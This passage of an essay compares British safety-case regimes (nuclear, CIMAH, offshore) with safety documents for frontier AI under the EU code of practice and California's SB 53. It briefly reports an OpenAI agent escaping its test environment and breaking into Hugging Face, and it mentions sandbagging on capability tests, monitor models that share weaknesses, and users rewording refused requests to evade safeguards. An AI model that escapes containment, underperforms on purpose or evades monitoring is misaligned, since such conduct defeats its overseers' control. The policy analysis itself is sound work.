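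Mansfield also expected some conflict between fixed numerical standards and the duty to do whatever was reasonably practicable, although he thought HSE and the companies could usually resolve it. The nuclear inspectors had faced the same problem in 1979 and kept most of their figures as guidance for assessors. HSE took a similar approach with refuges, where it would suggest the first benchmarks and companies would later set their own.

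### How much was new

The modern British regime arguably began with Piper Alpha, because an offshore safety case determined whether a platform could operate, whereas a CIMAH report only gave the regulator information. Wakeham described the principal recommendation as a fundamental change in offshore regulation, and Barrell said the new rules went considerably beyond CIMAH. Both men had some reason to emphasise the change, since Wakeham's department had regulated Piper Alpha and Barrell ran the new system.

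But almost everything the inquiry added to the CIMAH model already existed elsewhere in Britain. Nuclear regulation combined consent before start-up, numerical risk assessment and criminal penalties. Even the refuge had a precedent of sorts, since Pape compared it with the protected control rooms that the ACMH had discussed for chemical works. Only the legal duty to audit the management system seems to have been largely new.

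Some companies had also been moving in this direction. Wendes said that BP had realised years earlier that good engineering practice, approved standards and inspection could not identify every route to a major accident. For BP, safety cases developed naturally from existing practice, although preparing them for all its platforms at once cost several million pounds. But Wilkinson mentions an independent survey which found that some operators had formalised their safety management systems for the first time because of the new rules.

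On this evidence, the Piper Alpha inquiry extended an existing British approach to offshore oil and gas and combined parts of it that had been separate. Platform workers gained a new regime, much stronger than the one chemical workers had. The offshore rules also influenced those for the railways, where the government applied similar ones in 1994.

Wilkinson gives two examples of what the change achieved. One operator, anticipating the regulations, decided to move its living quarters to a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge. It chose the distance by predicting the effects of a failure in one of the pipes that carry oil or gas up from the seabed. Another operator found, while preparing its safety case, that long sections of pressure relief pipe had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on the problem. Both changes came from the operators' own analysis, the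 part of the scheme that Cullen had borrowed from CIMAH. The operators may have looked harder because they knew HSE could reject their safety cases.

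## Where AI writing begins the history of safety cases, and why

Of twelve texts about AI published since 2023, eight give no starting point for the history of safety cases, and none begins with chemical sites. Two begin with the nuclear industry in 1965, one with accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, and one with Piper Alpha, the 1988 disaster that led to offshore rules with "safety case" in their title.

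### The twelve texts

Since 2024, researchers have taken a lot of interest in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They want a company to argue in writing, with evidence, that a model is safe enough before releasing it. Many of them bring up the history of safety cases to justify the idea, because older industries already work this way.

Each of the twelve texts introduces safety cases to readers interested in AI, and half date from 2025 or 2026. The group includes two papers from 2024 whose definitions later writers have used, several works by safety engineers, and some policy papers that mention safety cases only briefly. The group is hand-picked, so the proportions may differ in AI writing as a whole. For this count, a text has a starting point if its introduction to safety cases links their origin to a date, law, accident or period.

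The texts represent about ten separate views, because Ibrahim Habli is an author of both papers that give 1965, and two of the texts that give no date come from the same government institute.

### The four that give a starting point

Chen, Deng and Du (2023) used Piper Alpha as a starting point in *Trusta*, a paper about a program that uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to help engineers write and check assurance cases. An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but it can also cover other properties, such as security. Chen and colleagues traced the theory to Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher who wrote about logical reasoning in 1958, and thought the Piper Alpha disaster had strongly influenced how assurance cases developed and came into wide practical use.

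Even they did not quite claim that safety cases began in 1988. Their point about wide use is reasonable, because the government applied similar rules to the railways two years after the offshore regulations. But their account omits that nuclear and chemical operators were already writing safety documents. Toulmin's role is also doubtful as legal history. Ministers introduced the first nuclear licensing Bill in 1958, the year he published *The Uses of Argument*, but they did so for practical reasons. Toulmin probably matters more to how engineers later set out their arguments than to why the law required them.

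Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, which has studied safety cases for decades, gave the fullest history of the twelve in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). In their account, the British nuclear industry first adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire. Offshore oil followed after Piper Alpha, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. They also said that safety cases had been an accepted method "for six decades", consistent with the 1965 date. Nuclear licensing, however, began in 1959.

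In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also begin with the nuclear industry in 1965, and say that Britain "formally" introduced the safety case then. The word "formally" makes the date harder to defend, because the 1965 Act does not mention a safety case.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) gave a period rather than a year for the origin of safety cases. They wrote that safety cases emerged in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety had traditionally meant following rules about product design. Accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s then led people to question those rules. That period would include the Sea Gem, Flixborough, Seveso and Piper Alpha, but not Windscale. Buhl and colleagues named no accident or law, so their account is hard to check, but it is closer to the history of chemical-site safety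 reports than any other account in the group.

Human writers have also started the history of safety cases with the nuclear industry. Smith, Sayari Nejad and Wassyng (2019) began with Windscale in *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases*, a paper on medical imaging software. A few lines later, they wrote that the European safety community had used assurance cases widely for over 20 years. A hurried reader could date the start of that history to either the late 1950s or the late 1990s.

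### The eight that give none

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) introduced the safety case as a method used in six British industries, but they did not name the industries or say when any of them began using it. They borrowed from the older nuclear regime without describing its history when they recommended that AI regulators publish guidelines like the UK nuclear regulator's Safety Assessment Principles, which date back to 1979.

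Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby plainly knew the history. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they wrote that they were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they referred readers to an earlier paper for some of the background. Their 2024 paper was about what AI developers could learn from the engineering of critical systems such as aircraft flight controls, so they had no particular need to explain where the method came from.

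The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) has published several posts about safety cases. In the first, from 2024, AISI defined a safety case in relation to the particular setting in which a developer trains or deploys an AI system. In a later post, it called safety cases "a widely used technique" and cited four works in support. Neither the definition nor the description includes a date.

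The remaining four are policy papers, all from 2025:

- *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes safety cases as already common in aviation and nuclear power, almost exactly the wording that Buhl and colleagues had used.
- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares them with the documents required for building and running nuclear power stations.
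- *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) lists the nuclear, automotive and aviation industries as users, and connects safety cases with licensing.
- *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) presents the AI safety case as a new version of an existing method.

The paper on the nuclear sector is a good example of how little of the British history has reached AI writing. It counts oil and gas among the high-hazard industries but omits it from its list of industries that use safety cases. Anyone who thought the history began with Piper Alpha would be unlikely to leave oil and gas off that list.

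| Text | Starting point | Main sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Theory in 1958; wide use after Piper Alpha in 1988 | Toulmin, and a reference on the disaster |
| Habli and colleagues | Nuclear industry, 1965 | Arnold's history of the Windscale accident |
| Feakins and colleagues | Nuclear industry, 1965 | The Nimrod Review of 2009 |
| Buhl and colleagues | Accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s | Leveson (2011) and Kelly (2017) |
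| Clymer and colleagues | None | Sujan and colleagues (2016) |
| Bloomfield and Rushby | None | An earlier paper, for the history |
| AISI, first post | None | None with the definition |
| AISI, later post | None | Inge (2007), Sujan and colleagues (2016) and two others |
| *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* | None | Earlier work on frontier AI |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | None | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
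| *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* | None | None for the list of industries |
| *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* | None | Defence Standard 00-56 and earlier AI papers |

### Where the citations lead

Much of the later AI writing draws on Clymer and Buhl. Feakins and colleagues found that two prominent documents, the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* and the *International AI Safety Report*, used both papers to define safety cases. Feakins and colleagues also connected this work with the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of the two papers gives no history and the other gives a few sentences, so writers who rely on them will have little history to pass on.

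Clymer and Buhl in turn relied on surveys of how different industries use safety cases. Clymer, Buhl, Habli and AISI all cited the most popular one, which Sujan and colleagues published in 2016. Buhl also cited Inge's 2007 survey and *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, a 2012 survey by the Health Foundation, a British charity. Sujan and colleagues were also writing with healthcare in mind, so AI authors have learned about British industry partly from people who were asking whether hospitals should copy it.

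They mostly cite these surveys to show that many industries use safety cases. That point needs no dates, which is probably the main reason eight of the twelve texts give none. Mark Sujan co-wrote *The BIG Argument*, so his work underlies both Clymer's undated sentence and one of the fuller histories.

AI papers cite Leveson's 2011 paper for different points. Buhl and colleagues cited it for the older approach based on design rules, and again for the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance. Clymer and colleagues cited it only for the criticism that the people who write and assess safety cases may overlook important dangers.

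Clymer and colleagues also cited the Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, for its warnings about bad safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cited the same review for the 1965 date. If that citation is correct, the review gave Clymer and colleagues a starting date, but they did not use that date.

The usual definition of a safety case comes from another source, the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. Buhl and colleagues, Habli and colleagues, and Feakins and colleagues all took their definitions from versions of this standard, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* also cites it. Writers on AI thus take their definition from military procurement and add the nuclear industry as an example.

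The missing history was available in the literature on industrial safety law. Wilkinson's 2002 general account of safety cases covered nuclear, chemical and offshore regulation together, and Lord Cullen discussed CIMAH at length in his 1996 lecture. The AI citations lead mainly to defence standards, software engineering and healthcare instead.

### What gets lost on the way

Second-hand history can cause misunderstandings. Feakins and colleagues gave the example of a 2025 paper in which Bowen and others cited a 1997 Ministry of Defence standard and took it to mean that safety evaluations need only confirm one convincing safety case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues thought this reading was questionable even for the defence rules. It does not describe the nuclear and chemical regimes, which both required regular reviews.

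Feakins and colleagues also criticised Clymer and colleagues for recommending "risk cases", in which independent experts argue that a system is dangerous, alongside safety cases. They said that the risk case was meant to replace the safety case, and that the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected it. The criticism is a little harsh, because Clymer and colleagues correctly reported that Haddon-Cave wanted to change safety cases into risk cases, and then made a different proposal. But they did not mention that the British authorities had rejected the idea, and the *International AI Safety Report* later cited their recommendation.

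The history matters to the argument for AI safety cases because Clymer and Buhl both justified the method partly by its use in other industries. That justification works only if the AI version keeps the features that made the method useful there. Feakins and colleagues' more basic objection was that it often did not, because writers on AI concentrated on testing a finished model shortly before release, while other industries build the safety argument from the start of design until the system goes out of use.

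### Why an author might choose 1988

One example among twelve is not much of a pattern to explain. No author explains their choice of starting point, so any account of their reasons is partly conjecture, though some explanations have better support than others.

The disaster's fame is the best-supported explanation for why AI writing begins the history with Piper Alpha. The disaster led to one inquiry and one well-known report. Chen and colleagues named the disaster as the influence, without mentioning the regulations that followed. Authors can also use Cullen's report to explain why safety cases are useful. Habli and colleagues cited it for what they considered the most important benefit of a safety case, which is that it can assure operators that they have understood and controlled their own risks.

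The other two regimes are much harder to describe in a sentence. Nuclear licensing came from the Windscale inquiries and an Act that was largely about insurance. The chemical rules came from a British committee's work and an overlapping European directive. Some authors probably prefer the Piper Alpha story because it is simpler to tell, though this is conjecture.

The title of the 1992 offshore regulations may also lead writers to begin in 1988, because it contains the words "safety case". The nuclear Acts never use those words, and CIMAH required a "report". There is some evidence that the title attracts attention. Feakins and colleagues chose the offshore regulations as their example of a law requiring safety cases in the energy industry, even though they had dated safety cases to the nuclear industry earlier in the same paper. But they still began with the nuclear industry, so the title's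 effect on anyone's starting date remains a guess.

This small sample does not support a third possibility, that writers start in 1988 because it suits a story about prescriptive rules giving way to goal-setting ones. The story is well documented in AI writing. Buhl and colleagues contrasted safety cases with design rules, and Habli and colleagues described a shift from "compliance-based to goal-based approaches". But both groups began their histories in the 1960s, and Chen and colleagues, who chose Piper Alpha, did not use the contrast to explain its importance.

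In slides on safety legislation, the British consultancy NCC Group (2026) traced safety cases to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. It presented the Act as the answer to a "plethora of prescriptive rules and regulations" and said that safety cases developed because people then needed evidence to justify why an activity was safe. This fits the Robens report well, but it leaves out the nuclear operators, who by then had been submitting safety documents for over a decade.

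The contrast fits the offshore changes better than it fits the nuclear industry. Cullen wanted regulations that set objectives to replace many detailed rules. Before 1959, however, the electricity boards had no large set of detailed reactor rules to replace, and licensing added to their binding requirements. Habli and colleagues chose a better starting point than Chen and colleagues did, but their explanation for it suits the changes after Piper Alpha.

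The research literature may also help explain this starting point. Habli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had been studying safety cases for over three decades, so that research began by about 1995, close to the offshore regulations. Much of it concerned how to set out an argument clearly, often as a diagram of claims and evidence. An author who traced this research to its start would reach the early 1990s, soon after Piper Alpha. This explanation would fit Chen and colleagues, whose program draws and checks such diagrams, but nothing in their paper confirms it.

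### The missing chemical regime

Of the three British regimes, the chemical one is the most neglected. Seven of the twelve texts name the nuclear industry as a user of safety cases or as their origin, and three mention Piper Alpha or the offshore regulations. Three mention chemical or petrochemical companies, but only in lists of industries, and none of these three describes CIMAH. At least six mention aviation or aerospace.

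The gap is clearest in the history by Habli and colleagues, because they tell it as a series of disasters, each followed by safety cases in a new industry. Flixborough would fit that pattern, since it led to the ACMH and eventually to CIMAH, but their account skips from the nuclear industry in 1965 to the accidents of the late 1980s. They called it "a very brief overview", so they had to leave things out. But the omission makes Piper Alpha look like Britain's first use of the nuclear approach in another industry, and it leaves out the model that Cullen actually used.

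The name "safety report" is one likely cause. The European directive may be another, since it makes the chemical rules look as if they came from Europe. Both explanations are conjecture.

One could also reasonably leave CIMAH out, because a report that met Schedule 6 of the CIMAH Regulations might not count as a safety case. Schedule 6 mainly required information, and Buhl and colleagues insisted that a safety case is an argument about outcomes and "not just a collection of decision-relevant information". But none of the twelve texts makes this argument for leaving CIMAH out, and it would also count against the 1965 date, because the Nuclear Installations Act did not require a written argument either. If the practice of the nuclear inspectors counts, then so should the demonstration that regulation 4 of CIMAH required.

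Broader comparisons between AI and other industries have the same gap. In October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* drew lessons from the regulation of medicines, food, finance, transport, energy and communications. To suggest how much AI regulation might cost, it listed the budgets and staff of seven British regulators. The list includes the Office for Nuclear Regulation, with about £90 million a year and 671 staff, but omits HSE, which regulated chemical sites.

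Even AI writing that draws on nuclear history usually leaves out British licensing. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many were about arms races, treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Her section on domestic safety, which she called a relatively new area of study, named only American regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. This suggests that AI researchers think first of weapons when they think of nuclear history. However, her search terms included "arms control" and "nonproliferation", which would have favoured work on weapons, so the review may have missed studies of the British system.

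The neglect of the chemical regime matters in practice because AI authors say they lack evidence on whether safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues wrote that practitioners mostly considered safety cases effective, but that there was little empirical evidence. Habli and colleagues said that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive proof that they help. HSE's verdicts on the early chemical-site reports and the later survey of operators would give these authors an unusual amount of evidence, though not enough to settle the question.

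## How AI rules and proposals compare with the earlier regimes

Neither the European Union nor California requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier AI model. Developers must write safety documents, but nobody outside the company has to accept them before the release. In British terms this is submission, as under CIMAH, rather than licensing or acceptance. Writers on AI have drawn comparisons with nuclear licensing, but neither they nor the drafters of the AI rules have made the comparison with CIMAH. That comparison is an interpretation and is not evidence that CIMAH influenced them.

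### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those large enough to affect society as a whole. A voluntary code published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must find another way to show that they comply.

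*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to submit a "Model Report" that describes the model and how it should behave, justifies in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, and states what would make that justification fail. The signatory must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs with the results of each relevant test. Such a report is closer to a safety case than a CIMAH report was, because Schedule 6 never required an operator to argue that its precautions were adequate.

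The European Commission's AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full version can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends its justification without delay. A chemical operator had to send its report three months before starting operations. HSE often took much longer than that to assess a report, but it had a chance to object before the plant ran.

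The signatory also decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objected that the Office was enforcing against definitions it had little power over. For example, companies choose when to stop testing but do not have to disclose this as a decision. HSE's assessors had a similar problem, since they had no specific criteria for accepting or rejecting a CIMAH report.

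The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, test a model, require changes, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September a Commission spokesman mentioned recall as a possibility "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

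The Commission can stop a release, but only by taking action. The nuclear inspectors could withhold consent, and the operator lost money until it satisfied them. If the AI Office is slow, the developer loses no money, because the model stays on sale.

So far the EU AI Office has mostly requested information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews article, says the Office wrote to the two companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. HSE had used regulation 9 of CIMAH in much the same way.

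### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, by the time they deploy a new model, a report summarising their assessment of those risks. They also send a state emergency agency summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

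SB 53 does not require any official to accept these documents, and it gives no one the power to hold back a release. California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. Under the 1992 offshore regulations, operators could also be prosecuted for departing from their own procedures. But HSE had accepted those procedures first, whereas a Californian developer decides alone what to promise and so has a reason to promise little.

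The public can see more under SB 53 than it could under CIMAH. People living near a chemical works had no right to see its safety report, while anyone can read a Californian developer's framework and model reports, except for any parts the developer may withhold for reasons such as trade secrets.

### Reports under companies' own policies

Before these laws applied, many developers had promised to write safety documents. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues counted 16 companies that had committed to publishing a safety framework and four that had published one. These frameworks typically list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions the company will take if a model acquires them. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a particular model's tests and safeguards.

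Buhl and colleagues thought system cards already contained the beginnings of a safety argument, but said a proper safety case would also have to justify the framework itself. For example, a company might show that its model was below every threshold it had set without explaining why a model below those thresholds was safe.

If only a company's own policy requires the document, the company decides when to write it, who reads it and whether to go ahead. This arrangement fits none of the three British categories. The nearest British precedent is ICI's private hazard analysis for its ethylene oxide plant.

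| Arrangement | Who writes | What triggers the duty | Who reads the document | Who can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | A provider that has signed | Putting a model on the market | The AI Office | The provider, or the Commission using its enforcement powers |
| SB 53 | A large developer | Deploying a new model | The public | The developer |
| Company policy | The company | A release or threshold the company has chosen | Its managers, and the public if it publishes | The company |
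| CIMAH | The operator of a top-tier site | Holding a set quantity of a substance | HSE | The operator, or HSE using its general powers |
| Nuclear licensing | The licensee | Installing or operating a reactor | The NII | The regulator, by withholding consent |

### What AI authors want regulators to do

Buhl and colleagues described several ways a regulator could use safety cases. In the weakest form of submission, it could collect them without any power to penalise the developer or restrict the model. It could use them to judge whether a developer had met a legal duty to manage risk or, later, whether the developer had been negligent. It could also require approval before release.

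They thought regulators should build expertise before moving to approval, perhaps through a provisional body that at first only gave advice and later gained the power to make decisions. They also suggested that developers commit to releasing future models only after each model's safety case had passed an internal review. Together, these proposals imply a system that starts with submission and may later require acceptance.

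Buhl and colleagues included onshore petrochemical sites among their examples of industries where a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence, citing British rules of 2015. CIMAH never required such approval. Anyone relying on their account would miss CIMAH, the British regime that most resembles the EU's present one.

The small number of developers makes the argument for requiring approval stronger for frontier AI than it was for chemical works. The ACMH's practical objection to licensing chemical works was that there were many companies with very different processes. Only a handful of well-funded companies develop frontier AI, so in this respect the industry is more like nuclear power in 1959.

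Clymer and colleagues proposed something closer to licensing. A regulator or industry committee would certify an AI system for a limited "deployment window" and reassess the system before extending it. Auditors would monitor the system throughout, and the regulator would revoke the certificate if new evidence undermined the safety case. Clymer and colleagues also wanted lower limits on the probability of worse outcomes, which is the reasoning behind Farmer's line.

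One AI proposal gives a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe during a deployment window as an example of an acceptable limit. If developers made a hundred separate deployments that each just met this limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10 per cent. The nuclear inspectors had dealt with this problem by considering a whole programme of reactors as well as each reactor.

Clymer and colleagues also recommended turning guidelines into hard standards where possible. Feakins and colleagues objected that this would undermine the flexibility that justifies safety cases. The nuclear inspectors mostly took the same view in 1979, when they kept their figures as guidance. But they made the maximum radiation doses absolute, and the government required shutdown valves on offshore pipelines regardless of the operator's safety case. The British regimes combined a few fixed rules with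 a general duty to reduce risk, which is close to what Clymer and colleagues suggested.

### The objection to focusing on release

Feakins and colleagues complained that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy, and they compared AI models with aircraft engines to explain why this is a problem. Engineers consider an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not merely because it passed tests before entering service. An AI developer would similarly have to explain its earlier choices, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data or whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot easily follow.

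The criticism fits Clymer and colleagues fairly well, since they said they were focusing on deployment decisions, although they also wanted monitoring afterwards. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommended starting the safety case while planning a training run and updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledged this but thought the discussion was too brief.

British nuclear practice supports the objection. After the dispute at Hartlepool, inspectors examined a safety report before construction. Offshore operators also had to submit a separate safety case for the design of a fixed platform. CIMAH supports the objection less well, because a chemical company could build its plant before sending its report. Not all established practice therefore covered the whole life of a system.

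The EU code's commitments apply both before and after the Model Report is due. Signatories commit to running lighter tests at chosen points during development and to continuing only if the risks are acceptable. They must update the report after a serious incident or an important change, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models, compared with every three years under CIMAH. But a company does not have to send a Model Report on a model it never puts on the market.

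This gap became important in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), pointed out that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release, so it was unclear whether the Act's duties applied. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same question. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but might not cover future ones.

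Nuclear law avoided this gap by requiring a company to have a licence to install a reactor, well before it sold any electricity. American states have moved some way towards this. According to 虎嗅网, SB 53 counts retraining towards its computing threshold, though its main disclosure duty still depends on deployment, and an Illinois measure can be triggered by development itself.

### Tonnes of chlorine and computing power

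CIMAH duties depended on how much of a dangerous substance a site held, which an operator could measure. Under the original rules, a site that only stored chlorine needed a safety report if it held 200 tonnes or more. The quantity also limited the possible harm, since a 60-tonne tank could not release more than 60 tonnes.

AI laws set their thresholds by the computing power used in training. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Developers can estimate these figures reasonably well, but they are a poorer guide to danger than tonnage is for chemicals. Chlorine was no more poisonous when Britain lowered its chlorine thresholds in 1988 than it had been before, whereas a better training method can produce an equally capable model with less computing power, which may take it below the threshold. Samwald and colleagues seem to have anticipated this,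 because signatories to their code of practice must tell the AI Office about new designs that greatly improve efficiency.

Training compute does not limit the harm a model can do either, because users can run many copies of it, connect it to other software or give it more time to work on a problem.

A capability threshold is probably a closer equivalent to a quantity of chlorine, because it concerns what the model can do. Clymer and colleagues explained how a developer might test whether a model has reached one. Experts list ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, then devise safe "proxy tasks" that the model would have to be able to do before it could help cause one. For example, to see whether a model could help make a biological weapon, they might check whether it can answer more than half of a set of relevant questions. They then train the model further on examples of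 the tasks done successfully, in case it has an ability that ordinary questions did not reveal.

If the model passes the test, the developer has a clear warning, but the developer learns less from a failure than an operator learns from weighing a tank, because users may find better ways to use the model after release and an advanced model might deliberately perform badly. Clymer and colleagues therefore wanted a margin of safety, which a developer could show by finding that the model also failed much easier versions of the task.

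These tests are also hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that providers used different methods, baselines and formats to evaluate biological risks. It added that they mostly tested models as they would be released to the public, and less consistently considered special access for trusted users.

### Listing and counting the faults

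A nuclear operator could list the faults that might affect a reactor, group similar ones and analyse the worst in each group. The EU code starts in a similar way. The company identifies systemic risks, including some that every signatory must consider, and writes scenarios for each. But Buhl and colleagues thought it virtually impossible to assess every scenario for a model that the public could use for almost anything. Grouping would help only if the developer knew which scenario in each group was the worst.

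What belongs on the list of hazards is not settled. Feakins and colleagues asked, for example, whether a model pursuing a goal that its developers had specified wrongly becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who should decide.

Clymer and colleagues tried to organise the argument by the reason a catastrophe would not happen:

- the model is not capable of causing one
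- safeguards such as monitoring prevent it
- the model reliably behaves as intended
- trustworthy AI advisers have judged the system safe.

The first argument stops working as models become more capable. Buhl and colleagues said that developers had no well-established methods for supporting the other three.

Quantifying AI risk is harder still. In Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case, a risk is unacceptable if its chance of causing at least 1,000 deaths is one in 10 million a year or more. The Sizewell procedure used the same figure, perhaps by coincidence, for a single accident with a large uncontrolled release. But Sizewell's engineers could at least calculate the risk by multiplying the frequency of a fault by the chance that the protection would fail, although critics doubted the results.

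An AI developer has no long record of failures to draw on, and its safeguards have to work against people who adapt. Unlike a failed pump, a user can try to get around a safeguard, for example by repeatedly rewording a refused request. If the developer uses a second AI model to watch the first, the two may share a weakness, much as programmers working separately sometimes made the same mistake. Feakins and colleagues expected many quantitative methods from other industries to be difficult to apply to frontier AI, but thought the basic steps of a risk assessment would transfer.

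### Whether chemical reports began any better

Chemical companies also started with poor data and unsupported assumptions, and HSE was short of experienced inspectors when their safety reports arrived. Britain required the reports anyway, and HSE found out what was missing by reading them.

The AI Office is similarly short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. HSE wanted about 400 staff for its offshore division, which had to accept every safety case. The jobs differ, but the figures suggest that the Office would need many more staff to approve AI models before release.

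The chemical precedent is a good argument for requiring AI developers to report before the science is mature. Buhl and colleagues said that developers would improve their methods by writing safety cases, but that decision-makers should not rely on the early ones.

The experience with chemical-site reports is a weaker answer to doubts about whether safety reports can show that an AI model is safe. Chemical engineers had few records of large accidents, but they understood how chlorine behaved and could test a valve as often as they liked. They also had time to improve their reports. HSE thought most reports dealt satisfactorily with the early faults by about the time of their nine-year reviews, when many of the plants were still running. AI developers often replace their leading models within a year, so much of the evidence about one model may be out of date before a regulator has learned how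 to judge it.
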